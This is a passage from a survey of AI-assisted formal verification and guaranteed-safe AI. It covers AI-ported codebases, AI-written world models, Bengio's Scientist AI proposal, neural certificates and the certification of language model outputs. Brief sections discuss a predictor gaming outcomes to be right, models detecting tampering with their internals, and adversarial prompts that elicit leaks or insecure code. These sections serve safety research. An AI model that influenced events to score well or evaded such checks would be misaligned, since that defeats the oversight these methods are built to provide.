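The other bug was in the *runtime*, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. Computers do this arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result wraps around to 23. The program could then write far past the end of a 23-byte space. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that point, but it did not invalidate any proofs, because they had assumed a correct runtime.

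kirancodes recalls that researchers who tested the CompCert compiler with random programs in 2011 similarly found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations.

Specifications can also leave out something important. The work on curve25519-dalek proves that functions return the right results, but not that they always take the same time. If the running time depends on a secret key, an attacker may be able to recover the key by timing the function. In the SPARK collection, the verifier missed some defects that the developers found only by comparing outputs with known answers, connecting the software to other implementations or having people review the specifications. Verified systems therefore still need testing, especially where they meet unverified code.

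### Two large rewrites without proofs

The largest AI rewrites of 2026 relied on tests and review. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside web browsers, was written in Zig and had many memory errors. Its creator wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects most such errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 Claude agents ported 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner, Bun's creator, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

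For each piece of code, one agent wrote the Rust version and at least two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the first agent's reasoning. Sumner merged the result after it passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms. On one platform, the suite had about 60,000 tests with 1.4 million checks.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one assertion (a line that checks a condition) in Bun also added a file to a list. Zig always runs that line, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so the file was never added and a feature broke. Trying to prove that the release build behaved like the original would have exposed this.

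Rust provides a limited formal guarantee, since its compiler rules out most memory errors in ordinary code. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers have to rule out some of these errors themselves, and Bun still includes libraries written in C and C++.

Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used the new version since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the program. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, was more skeptical. In late July, Bun still had no official release in Rust, and 2,475 code changes proposed by a bot were waiting for a decision.

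GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that this took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) notes that headlines credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use. In GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents.

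Both rewrites are in use, but they have no place on this reference's scale, because neither came with a proof of correctness.

### How far the position paper's two software examples have come

Example 4.1 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is to translate C programs into Rust with a proof that the two versions are equivalent. But C leaves some behavior undefined. For instance, the C standard allows anything to happen when the sum of two signed integers is too large to store. The right requirement is therefore usually refinement, which means that the Rust program only has to do one of the things the C program was allowed to do.

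AI can now translate a great deal of C, but methods for proving that the translations match the original are less advanced. *Heimdall* (2026) notes that most systems compare the original program and its translation by testing, which can miss differences that the tests never trigger. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes one such system, made for a DARPA program on translating C to Rust. VERT (2025) is an exception because it proves the two programs equivalent, though only up to a limit, such as a maximum number of passes through a loop.

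*Heimdall* requires a formal equivalence check before it accepts a translation, but it handles only eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) takes a more general approach, using LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for both C and Rust can produce. A proof at that level needs a formal account of one language instead of two. Example 4.1 thus exists for small, restricted programs (grade 2), but not yet for programs the size of Bun.

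Example 4.6 is to replace legacy software with verified software. lean-zip comes closest, but it has no finished fast version and its archive reader has no proof. The cryptographic projects verified existing code but didn't replace it, while Bun and Copilot replaced old code with new code that wasn't verified. AI has therefore replaced code and verified code, but on different programs, and nobody has yet done both for a large legacy system.

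Bun also shows why equivalence is sometimes the wrong goal. Its new version fixed 128 bugs that a strictly equivalent program would have kept. Someone has to decide which old behavior to preserve, and for a large program, making those decisions may be most of the work of writing the specification.

### Is the cost of proof collapsing?

De Moura argues that AI is making proof cheap enough for ordinary software and that AI's ability is no longer the main barrier. The cryptographic results support this. The first curve25519-dalek proof reportedly took three people five months of focused work, while CryptoProver needed less than half a day and $467. But Sun and colleagues caution that the figures are not directly comparable, because people had already prepared the contracts, the trusted facts and the order of work. CryptoProver had also been tuned on this library.

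The opposing view is that specification and maintenance now take most of the effort, but the two views are compatible. seL4's proofs took ten times as much effort as its design and implementation, or roughly 91% of the total. If the proofs had taken a hundredth of the effort and nothing else had changed, the project would have taken about a tenth as much effort overall, and design and implementation would have made up 91% of it.

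SWE-Proof gives fairly strong evidence that the quality of a specification matters. A correct specification helped the AI a great deal, but one it had to write itself did not help at all. For some programs, de Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct version as the specification and having AI prove that a fast version gives the same results. This suits compression or sorting but is much less useful for a program like Bun, whose correct behavior nobody can describe in a few hundred simple lines.

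Much less is known about maintenance. *KVerus* had to handle changes in Verus itself, and proofs that depend on automatic solvers can break when the solver changes. Sun and colleagues call maintaining AI-written proofs a pressing open question. Langley, who built a file decompressor in Lean, suggests on the blog ImperialViolet (2026) that with enough automation, developers may not need to worry nearly so much about how they engineer their proofs. At $467 per library, a team could have AI write new proofs for each release instead of repairing the old ones. People would still have to update the specifications whenever the intended behavior changed.

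## World models: probabilistic programs, learned theories and modeling languages

Before anyone can prove something about a power grid or a patient, someone has to write a mathematical model of it, a step that the verified libraries in the previous section didn't need because code is already a formal object. In 2024 engineers wrote the models behind verified aircraft and car controllers by hand, and AI-written models were research prototypes. By the end of 2025 AI systems could infer the rules of games and express them as programs. In 2026 AI agents built readable models of chemical reactions, blood sugar and nerve cells, each from 25 or fewer simulated experiments. None of these models has a proven error bound.

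### Programs written by language models

A *probabilistic program* is a simulation that includes chance. A program for blood sugar, for example, might describe how fast a patient absorbs a meal, how strongly insulin acts and how much the sensor's readings vary, with some of these numbers unknown. *Inference* uses measurements to estimate a range of plausible values for each unknown number. A language model can propose a program without anyone having to trust the model, because inference tests the program against data.

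Dürr (2026), in *AutoStan*, describes a very simple version of this loop. A coding agent, Claude Code, receives a dataset and 56 lines of general instructions. It writes a model in Stan, a widely used language for probabilistic programs. A script then fits the model and scores it on N observations that the agent cannot see:

score = −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ),

where p(yᵢ) is the probability that the fitted model gave to observation i. Lower scores are better, and both overconfidence and vagueness raise the score. The agent keeps or reverts each change and stops after three failures in a row or 20 attempts.

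In the main test, the data were 500 points from a wavy curve with uneven noise and about 6% corrupted readings. The agent's first model, a straight line, scored 2.16. Switching to a curve and an error distribution that tolerates outliers lowered the score to 1.32. The agent later added a sine wave, noise that varies along the curve and a separate component for corrupted readings, whose share it correctly estimated at about 6%. The final score was 1.23. The true process would have scored 1.14, and TabPFN, a leading black-box predictor, scored 1.25. Unlike TabPFN, the agent's model is a program that a statistician can read and criticize.

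The loop can also produce misleading results. On another dataset, the agent's model scored slightly better than the true process, and on a third, the agent found a bend in the data that did not exist. Dürr attributes both results to repeated scoring on the same hidden observations, which gradually stop being an independent test.

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, lets the agent choose its own experiments as well:

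1. A language model proposes candidate equations, which join a few standard ones.
2. Numerical software fits each candidate's unknown constants to the data.
3. The agent weights the candidates. In the chemistry and blood-sugar tests, the weight is proportional to exp(−BIC/2), where BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L. Here k is the number of constants, n the number of measurements and L the probability of the data under the fitted candidate. If one candidate's BIC is 6 points lower than another's, it gets about 20 times the weight.
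4. The agent runs the experiment on which the candidates disagree most.
5. If even the best candidate predicts badly, the language model proposes new ones.

The last step is necessary because the weights are only relative, so one candidate can end up with nearly all the weight even when every candidate is wrong.

The chemistry benchmark has 57 simulated reactions, whose speed can depend on seven inputs such as concentrations, temperature and acidity. The agent starts with three measurements and chooses 22 more. It needed far fewer experiments than a rival system to reach the same accuracy. For one reaction with an inhibitor and a temperature effect, the agent's formula after 15 measurements contained the true formula plus some superfluous factors. Its error was 0.033, below the pass mark of 0.05. The rival's formula raised temperature to the power 25.8 and had an error of 0.750.

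A less successful case shows what can go wrong in a safety proof. The true law was r = kE·Cᵅ, where r is the reaction's speed, E the amount of enzyme and C a concentration. The agent instead found

r = kE·Cⁿ / (Kⁿ + Cⁿ),

with an error of 0.115. The two formulas can nearly agree at low concentrations. At high ones the true speed keeps rising, while the agent's formula levels off at kE. An engineer who used it to prove that the reaction can never exceed a certain speed would have a valid proof of something false. A chemist reading the formula could at least ask whether the leveling off is real.

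The largest system in these tests is a diabetic patient's metabolism. Murphy's benchmark adapts a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted as a substitute for animal trials of insulin control. Each of its 30 virtual patients has 13 hidden variables. The agent received two six-hour recordings and chose four more from a menu of meals and insulin doses. It then predicted the effects of 12 new combinations, given the first 45 minutes of readings. Its models used at most six hidden variables and predicted better than standard statistical methods or a language model that predicted directly from the data. Murphy tested the predictions against the simulator, not on real patients.

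Work on simulated nerve cells showed the value of including randomness in a model. For one cell, a model with random fluctuations had a normalized error of 0.38 after ten recordings, while a deterministic model had an error of 7.41 because it missed much of the variation in the cell's firing.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* places AI-written programs at level 2, 3 or possibly 4 of its ladder, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Murphy's and Dürr's models are readable enough for the full expert audit that level 3 requires, but nobody has reported doing one, so they fit level 2 better. All of these are benchmark results (grade 1), except for a football model that Dürr fitted to real match data.

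Faster inference would allow larger models. For the nerve cells, Murphy's agent tracked 128 possible settings of a model's constants, each with 128 simulated histories, or 16,384 histories in all. Graphics processors can run such simulations in parallel. In *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference*, Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026) present GenJAX, a language and compiler for this purpose. They proved that its method of turning one-at-a-time programs into parallel ones is correct, and measured speeds comparable to those of code that experts had optimized by hand. The proof covers only this translation, so a model of a patient could still be wrong. Anyone can install GenJAX today and run models on a graphics processor.

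### Learning a distribution over theories

Relying only on the best model can hide a danger. Suppose three models have weights of 70%, 20% and 10% given the data. The first two predict no risk of an accident, and the third predicts a 50% chance. The best model then puts the risk at zero, but the weighted average is 5%. Murphy's chemistry agent predicts from its best model alone, though the blood-sugar version averages across models. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) treats the search for models as inference over possible programs, which gives the averaging a firmer basis.

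*Language and Experience* (2025) applies the idea to games. Each theory T is a program that states a game's rules and objectives. An agent updates its beliefs from its own experience E and from advice in words, L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T).

It estimates P(E | T) by running the program and comparing the results with what happened. A language model estimates how likely a person who believed T would be to give that advice. This works because a game has a limited set of possible rules, and a program can simulate each of them.

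Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal would extend the method to almost anything that can be stated in ordinary language. Its core, the Predictor, would receive a statement, such as a forecast of rain in Montreal on a certain day, and return the probability that it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the correct answer as the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs and all the training data. A neural network would approximate this posterior. A second component, the Explainer, would propose intermediate statements, somewhat like the lines of a proof sketch, and the Predictor would assign a probability to each.

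The training data would first go through *contextualization*, which separates established facts from records of what people said. Most text would enter as "this author claimed X", leaving the Predictor to estimate whether X is true. Suppose X starts with a probability of 50%, and a source would assert it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. One such assertion raises the probability of X to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. If the second source copied the first, the probability should stay at 80%. An AI trained to imitate text would learn mainly that people often repeat X.

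The second requirement is *consequence-invariance*, meaning that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the proposal, gives the example of a footballer who predicts a defeat and then throws the match to be right. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed dataset, so influencing events could not improve its score.

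Before releasing an answer, ordinary software would use the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm. It would measure the increase in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. In LawZero's example, answering a question about making a toxin would carry a 30% risk of harm. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the log-odds would rise from −4.6 to −0.8, an increase of about 3.7. The system would withhold its answer if the increase reached a set threshold.

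Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add more than a tolerated amount of risk even with this safeguard:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

The definition of R groups all possible Predictors by their training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply any group's dangerous share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The proof is a few lines long. After training, the dangerous share of every group is at most C · R, so the overall share is too.

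The difficult part is showing that C and R are small, for which Bengio and colleagues offer plausibility arguments. They argue that causing a serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are rare among random Predictors and which training does not directly favor. Nobody has measured either number. The bound also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or errors due to missing data. Because it measures danger using the ideal posterior, a Predictor can count as safe and still miss a hazard if the training data contain too little information about it.

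No one has yet tested these assumptions with a working Predictor. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm. Experiments on LawZero's *Research* page found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often tell when someone had disturbed their internal activity. That is relevant to whether an AI can notice that it is in training, but is not evidence about the Predictor's accuracy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* expected learned theories to reach level 2, or level 4 with further checks. If the Predictor's knowledge stayed inside a neural network and people could inspect only the Explainer's statements, even level 2 would be hard to justify.

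### A common language for models

A power grid combines switches that are on or off, voltages that vary continuously, and demand that depends partly on chance. Engineers have a suitable mathematical language for each, but a proof about the whole grid has to connect all three. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the revised plan for ARIA's programme, aims for a common language in which people and AI agents could express and combine all these kinds of model.

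The language should allow both Bayesian uncertainty, where the possibilities have probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where only the range of possibilities is given, like the disturbance of between −1 and 1 degree in the heater example. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most database software. The programme's plan sets a goal of delivering a reference definition with exact meanings and rules for combining models.

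The approach uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together, often using diagrams. Some of the software already runs. *Applied Category Theory for Modeling* lists AlgebraicRewriting, which suits simulations of many interacting agents, and Decapodes, which builds and solves the equations of processes such as heat flow. The Topos Institute's CatColab is a web application where several people can edit a model together, such as a diagram of feedback loops or of flows between stocks. It can find feedback loops in some kinds of diagram and simulate others as differential equations. The simulations' predictions have no proven error bound.

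Topos's British affiliate is working on the theory for ARIA. LocalCharts' *Double-operadic systems theory* describes a framework, still under development, for composing and comparing models. Comparison matters for level 4, which requires a proof that a simple model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one.

Composition is difficult because parts that are safe alone may not be safe together. Capucci and Myers (2026) study this problem for stability in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the target and decreases everywhere else as the system runs, which proves that the system settles at the target. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a guarantee about its own behavior that holds as long as its neighbors' guarantees hold.

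Two neighboring rooms make a simple example. Let x and y be their distances from the target temperature, and suppose that each minute

x becomes 0.5x + 0.2y, and y becomes 0.5y + 0.2x.

If both distances are at most c, each room will be within 0.7c of the target a minute later. The larger distance therefore shrinks by at least 30% a minute, so it serves as a Lyapunov function for the pair. Removing insulation between the rooms could raise the 0.2 to 0.6. Either room would still settle if its neighbor stayed at the target, but if both started equally far above it, their distances would grow by 10% a minute.

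A general theory of this kind could spare engineers from having to analyze a grid with thousands of components all at once. So far the theory is mathematical work that has not had a large application. A modeling language also can't be assigned an accuracy or level, because both depend on the models people write in it.

### How model errors accumulate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has a formula for how long a proof about an imperfect model remains useful. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

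(1 − e)ⁿ.

For e = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this is about 37%. If each step lasts a minute, 10,000 steps take about a week. To reach 99% over the same week, e must be about 0.000001.

Even this assumes that the error rate stays below e at every step, whatever happened in the earlier steps. If e is only the average risk at each step across many runs, the guarantee is 1 − ne. That is zero for the first set of numbers, because the errors could be spread so that every run contains exactly one, but still 99% for the second.

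It is also hard to show that e is so small. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it takes about three million steps without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million. At one step a minute, that would take nearly six years, and the system would have to stay the same throughout.

The AI-written models of 2026 come with average errors, but e cannot be worked out from these. The two can be very different. Even when a model is perfect, the actual outcome falls outside its 95% prediction interval one time in 20. If a proof treated the interval as a firm limit, and misses were independent, the limit would hold throughout 100 steps only 0.6% of the time, so a proof needs much wider limits.

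An AI's own choices can raise the error rate too. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) imagines a warehouse robot that discovers a rarely used shortcut. The robot's model predicts the route is safe because its data contain no forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that language models write world models in a form that existing verification software can check, and that this software mark poorly explored routes as uncertified. But current methods for estimating a learned model's error often assume that the data come from fixed conditions or that the robot has already explored everywhere.

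### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that adequate models of the physical world are out of reach for the most important threats. Proofs apply to symbols, and every link from symbols to the world is an approximation. For example, engineers verified the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover, but this guaranteed only that certain bugs were absent. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

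Living things are even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the whole body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A whole-body simulation would also need initial measurements. In 2024 researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that proofs about biology would need quantum chemistry and that biologists do not know what much of our RNA does.

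Nora Ammann replies to both critics that a model has to be sound but not precise. The heater's model, for example, needed only a range for the disturbance. Missing measurements likewise widen the range of possibilities instead of making a proof impossible. The proposal to check pairs of viral and human proteins, described in the first section, uses the same reasoning.

Ammann is right that soundness does not require precision, and this answers Dickson's demand for complete simulations. But it does not explain how to know whether a range is wide enough. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that imitates the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beat many human players, but, as Ammann notes, the simplification has no certified error bound. The example therefore shows that an imprecise model can be useful, but not that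 it is sound.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated harmful plans would show that the world is predictable enough to model. But a plan can succeed through constant correction, without an accurate forecast at the start. And even if the AI did have an accurate model, people might not be able to read it.

Murphy's results are the most relevant new evidence. The blood-sugar agent made useful forecasts from a smaller model and 45 minutes of readings, without ever measuring a patient's 13 hidden variables. This is evidence that prediction doesn't always require complete initial data. But the patients were simulated and followed equations by construction, so the experiments could not test Dickson's main point about the gap between symbols and the world. In a comment on Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, said he expected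 AI to become much more mathematically sophisticated within a decade. That happened in about two years, but better mathematics does not show which facts are missing from a model.

People are the hardest to model. The position paper suggests using *nondeterminism*, in which the model lists everything a person might do, without probabilities, and the proof must cover all of it. This is practical for a pedestrian's movements. If someone can move at most 3 meters per second, they will be within 6 meters of their current position after two seconds, and a car can plan around that circle. The model is still sound on a crowded street, but the circles may leave the car no room to move.

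No similar circle exists for what people may do after reading a message. If the model allows any reaction, every message could lead to a harmful one, so the verifier has to block every message. Someone would have to justify excluding any reactions from the model. Critics of Ammann's reply asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and the results since then do not provide one. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses language models to write small programs that imitate how people reason about unfamiliar situations. It is a proof of concept and describes likely reasoning without setting limits on what a person might conclude. Dürr's football model, which an AI agent built from a season of German league matches, assigned a geometric mean probability of about 21% to the outcomes that occurred. The agent's revisions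 together raised this figure by only about 2%.

Large groups can be easier to model than individuals. If each of a million households independently has a 1% chance of switching on a kettle in a given minute, the total will almost always be within 500 of 10,000. Ammann therefore recommends the framework for problems in which individual choices average out, such as managing a grid. But this averaging depends on households acting independently. When many households switch on their kettles at the end of a football match, the total can be many times higher, and a sound model has to allow for such surges.

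## Guarantees for controllers and neural networks

When a system involves chance, engineers can rarely prove that nothing will go wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore accepts a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, relative to a world model, even for a system with learned parts such as neural networks. In 2024, researchers could compute such bounds for small learned controllers. By the end of 2025, they could also bound how often a large language model gives an unacceptable answer to one particular prompt. In 2026, researchers tried to verify a whole language model over a range of inputs, but they used GPT-2, a model from 2019. All of these are benchmark results (grade 1).

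A sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9 on the verifier ladder, even if the bound is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. The bound can also be relative. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which makes sense for a power grid that sometimes fails even when no AI is involved.

### A certificate for a random walk

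A certificate is a compact mathematical object that implies a property and is cheaper to check than to find. Suppose a counter starts at 5 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, with equal probability. The process stops safely if the counter reaches 0 and fails if it reaches 100. The function V(x) = x/100 certifies that the probability of failure is at most 5%, because it meets three conditions:

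- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 at the point of failure.
- While the process is running, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The third condition holds because

½ · (x + 1)/100 + ½ · (x − 1)/100 = x/100.

The average of V over all possible runs therefore never rises above its starting value of 5/100. Every failed run counts as 1 in that average and no run counts as less than 0, so at most 5% of runs can fail. This bound holds however long the process runs, whereas the sum of per-minute risks in the heater example grew to 53% in a year.

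Now suppose that the true probability of a step up is 0.51. V then rises by 0.0002 per step on average, so it no longer meets the third condition. With r = 0.49/0.51, the true probability of failure is

(1 − r⁵)/(1 − r¹⁰⁰) ≈ 18.5%.

The proof about the fair walk is still correct, but the model was wrong. A more cautious model would include every walk in which the probability of a step up is at most 0.51. The function (1 − rˣ)/(1 − r¹⁰⁰) is a certificate for all of these walks, and its value at the start is 18.5%. Allowing for a small error in the model makes the guaranteed bound nearly four times as high.

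### Learned certificates for control systems

A formula like x/100 is too hard to guess for a drone in gusty wind, so researchers train a neural network to serve as V. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the general method. A proof rule lists the conditions that V must meet, and a network that meets them everywhere completes the proof. Training uses only sample states, so a separate tool has to check the conditions for all the others. If the tool finds a state where a condition fails, researchers can train the network on that state and check it again.

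*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) presents a way to train a controller and its certificate together. The goal is a *reach-avoid* guarantee that the system reaches its target before entering an unsafe region. The probability of success is at least 1 − 1/β if the certificate V starts at no more than 1, is at least β throughout the unsafe region, and falls on average until the system reaches its target. The random walk's certificate, rescaled to x/5, starts at 1 and equals 20 at failure, so the same calculation again limits the risk to 1/20.

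Such a bound may be far too pessimistic. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) gives certificates that bound a probability from both above and below, so the gap between the bounds shows how imprecise they are. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses certificates that change over time to give guarantees for either a fixed or an unlimited period. All of these bounds are sound once a tool has checked the conditions everywhere, so they belong at level 9.

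The neural controllers and certificates being verified are still small. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list two benchmarks of this kind in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One concerns the stability of a neural controller with six inputs and 275 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The other consists of neural certificates with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Time limits average about 30 seconds per question for the first and about 90 seconds for the second.

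Adding variables makes the check much harder. If a tool divided the range of each variable into 100 parts, two variables would give 10,000 cells to check, and six would give a trillion. Real tools divide the space more efficiently, but a power grid can have thousands of variables. This is partly why the work on combining guarantees for separate parts, described in the previous section, matters.

### Neural certificates for hardware designs

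Chip designers use *model checking* to check whether every possible execution of a circuit meets a specification. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to provide the proofs. The circuit contains no neural network, and its design file is an exact model of its behavior, apart from physical faults.

Their certificate is a *ranking function*, a number that never rises and that falls whenever the circuit moves closer to breaking the specification forever. For example, if a circuit must eventually answer every request, a countdown could start at 7 and fall by 1 in every clock cycle spent waiting. The wait must end because the countdown cannot go below 0. For complicated circuits, a neural network learns a suitable ranking function from random simulations. An automatic solver then checks the function over a single clock cycle from every possible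 state, which covers executions of any length.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 standard problems. For any time budget under five hours, it completed on average 60% more tasks than ABC and 34% more than nuXmv, two leading academic tools, and 11% more than the best commercial tool. The result is an outright proof, so it is level 9. They also converted the networks to the whole-number arithmetic that circuits use, so the solver's check involves no rounding errors.

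### Verifying the network itself

A verifier for neural networks takes a network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. For an image classifier, the range might be every image that differs from a photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in each pixel, and the property might be that the network still labels the image as a stop sign.

Most tools calculate limits on the neurons' values layer by layer. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes a = 2x, another computes b = x, and the output is a − b. If the tool stores only separate limits, with a between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, it calculates an output range of −1 to 2. If it stores a and b as formulas in x, the output simplifies to x, which lies between 0 and 1.

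Networks also contain functions with a bend, such as max(0, x), which the tool has to enclose between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, a suitable upper line is (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 this line gives 0.5, but the true value is 0. Splitting the range at 0 removes the error, because the function is straight on each side. But splitting 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion combinations, so tools try to split only where it helps.

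α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines these techniques on graphics processors, as the best tools did in 2025. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool settled 1,551, so nearly half of the questions were fairly easy. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write it over two months.

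| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Power systems | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 10 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1.7 minutes |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes |

VGG-16 has been the largest network in the competition since 2022, even though tools have become faster and more reliable in those four years.

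The methods behind the leading tools are sound, which would put their proofs at level 9, but users currently have to trust the software. When a tool finds a counterexample, the organizers can run the network on it. Tools that report a proof don't have to supply one that a separate program could check. If two tools disagree, the organizers accept the reported violation only if its counterexample works, so a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. Rounding is also a problem, because many tools reason about exact numbers while real networks use approximate ones. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal.

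Recent gains in scale have come largely from better engineering. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called Scepter. Part of the analysis depends only on how a network's neurons are connected, so Scepter does that part once and reuses it for different inputs. It completed the widely used DeepPoly analysis on a network with 13.6 million neurons, while the largest network any competing implementation completed had about 968,000. A completed analysis can still be too imprecise to prove anything useful, but with 25 seconds per question, Scepter proved 68 properties for which the competing software ran out of time.

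Memory is another limit, because standard verification tools have to fit their data on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from the training of large models to get around this.

A proof that a classifier's answer stays the same covers only the network's output and includes no world model, so it is not yet a safety guarantee in the framework's sense. It would be one step in a larger proof, for instance that a car stops in time.

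### Language models

Language models are harder to verify because they are much larger and each predicted word depends on all the words before it. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first verification of GPT-2's next-word predictions from input to output. They used the 124-million-parameter version. The model first turns each word into a list of numbers, and the guarantee covers small changes to those numbers. The changes were typically 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the verified range contained no other sentence.

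One part of the calculation also relies on an error estimated from samples, which was doubled for GPT-2 as a safety margin. No counterexamples were found, but the margin is unproven, so the overall result falls below level 8 even though most steps are rigorous. The method took about 45 minutes per sample on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) computed sound bounds (level 9), one GPT-2 layer at a time, on how far a layer can differ from a simpler network used to interpret it. To cover the whole model, they propose proving that each layer's outputs stay within the range assumed for the next layer, but for one layer the assumed range was still about five times too small. Better tools will not solve the whole problem, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21%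 of cases, and no verifier can prove that those predictions are stable.

Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois, which also built Scepter, avoids this difficulty by considering one exact prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. The language model supplies the probability of each next word, and a fixed program checks every finished answer. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 70% and the unacceptable ones 20%. The other 10% is unexplored, so the probability of an acceptable answer is between 70% and 80%.

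These limits are sound no matter when the search stops, which puts them at level 9, unlike the asymptotic methods at levels 6 and 7. BEAVER can handle large models because it only has to run them, not analyze how they would respond to a range of inputs. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, BEAVER certified risk in up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling method did.

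Proving that a prompt is safe is much harder. A search can show that a model gives a bad answer at least 10% of the time by finding bad answers with that total probability. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it must find acceptable answers with a total probability above 99.9999%. If an answer has 100 words and each word is one of two equally likely options, there are about 10³⁰ possible answers, and no search can cover a noticeable share of them. The guarantee also depends on the program that judges the answers, which may be a simple text search or another AI model.

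To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to random samples of adversarial prompts. For every model and task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky. *Lumos* (2025), also from Singh's group, is a language for describing such distributions so that statistical methods can draw independent samples from them. These statistical certificates don't exactly match any level of the ladder. They are closest to level 3, where testers fill in templates at random, but they add a confidence interval.

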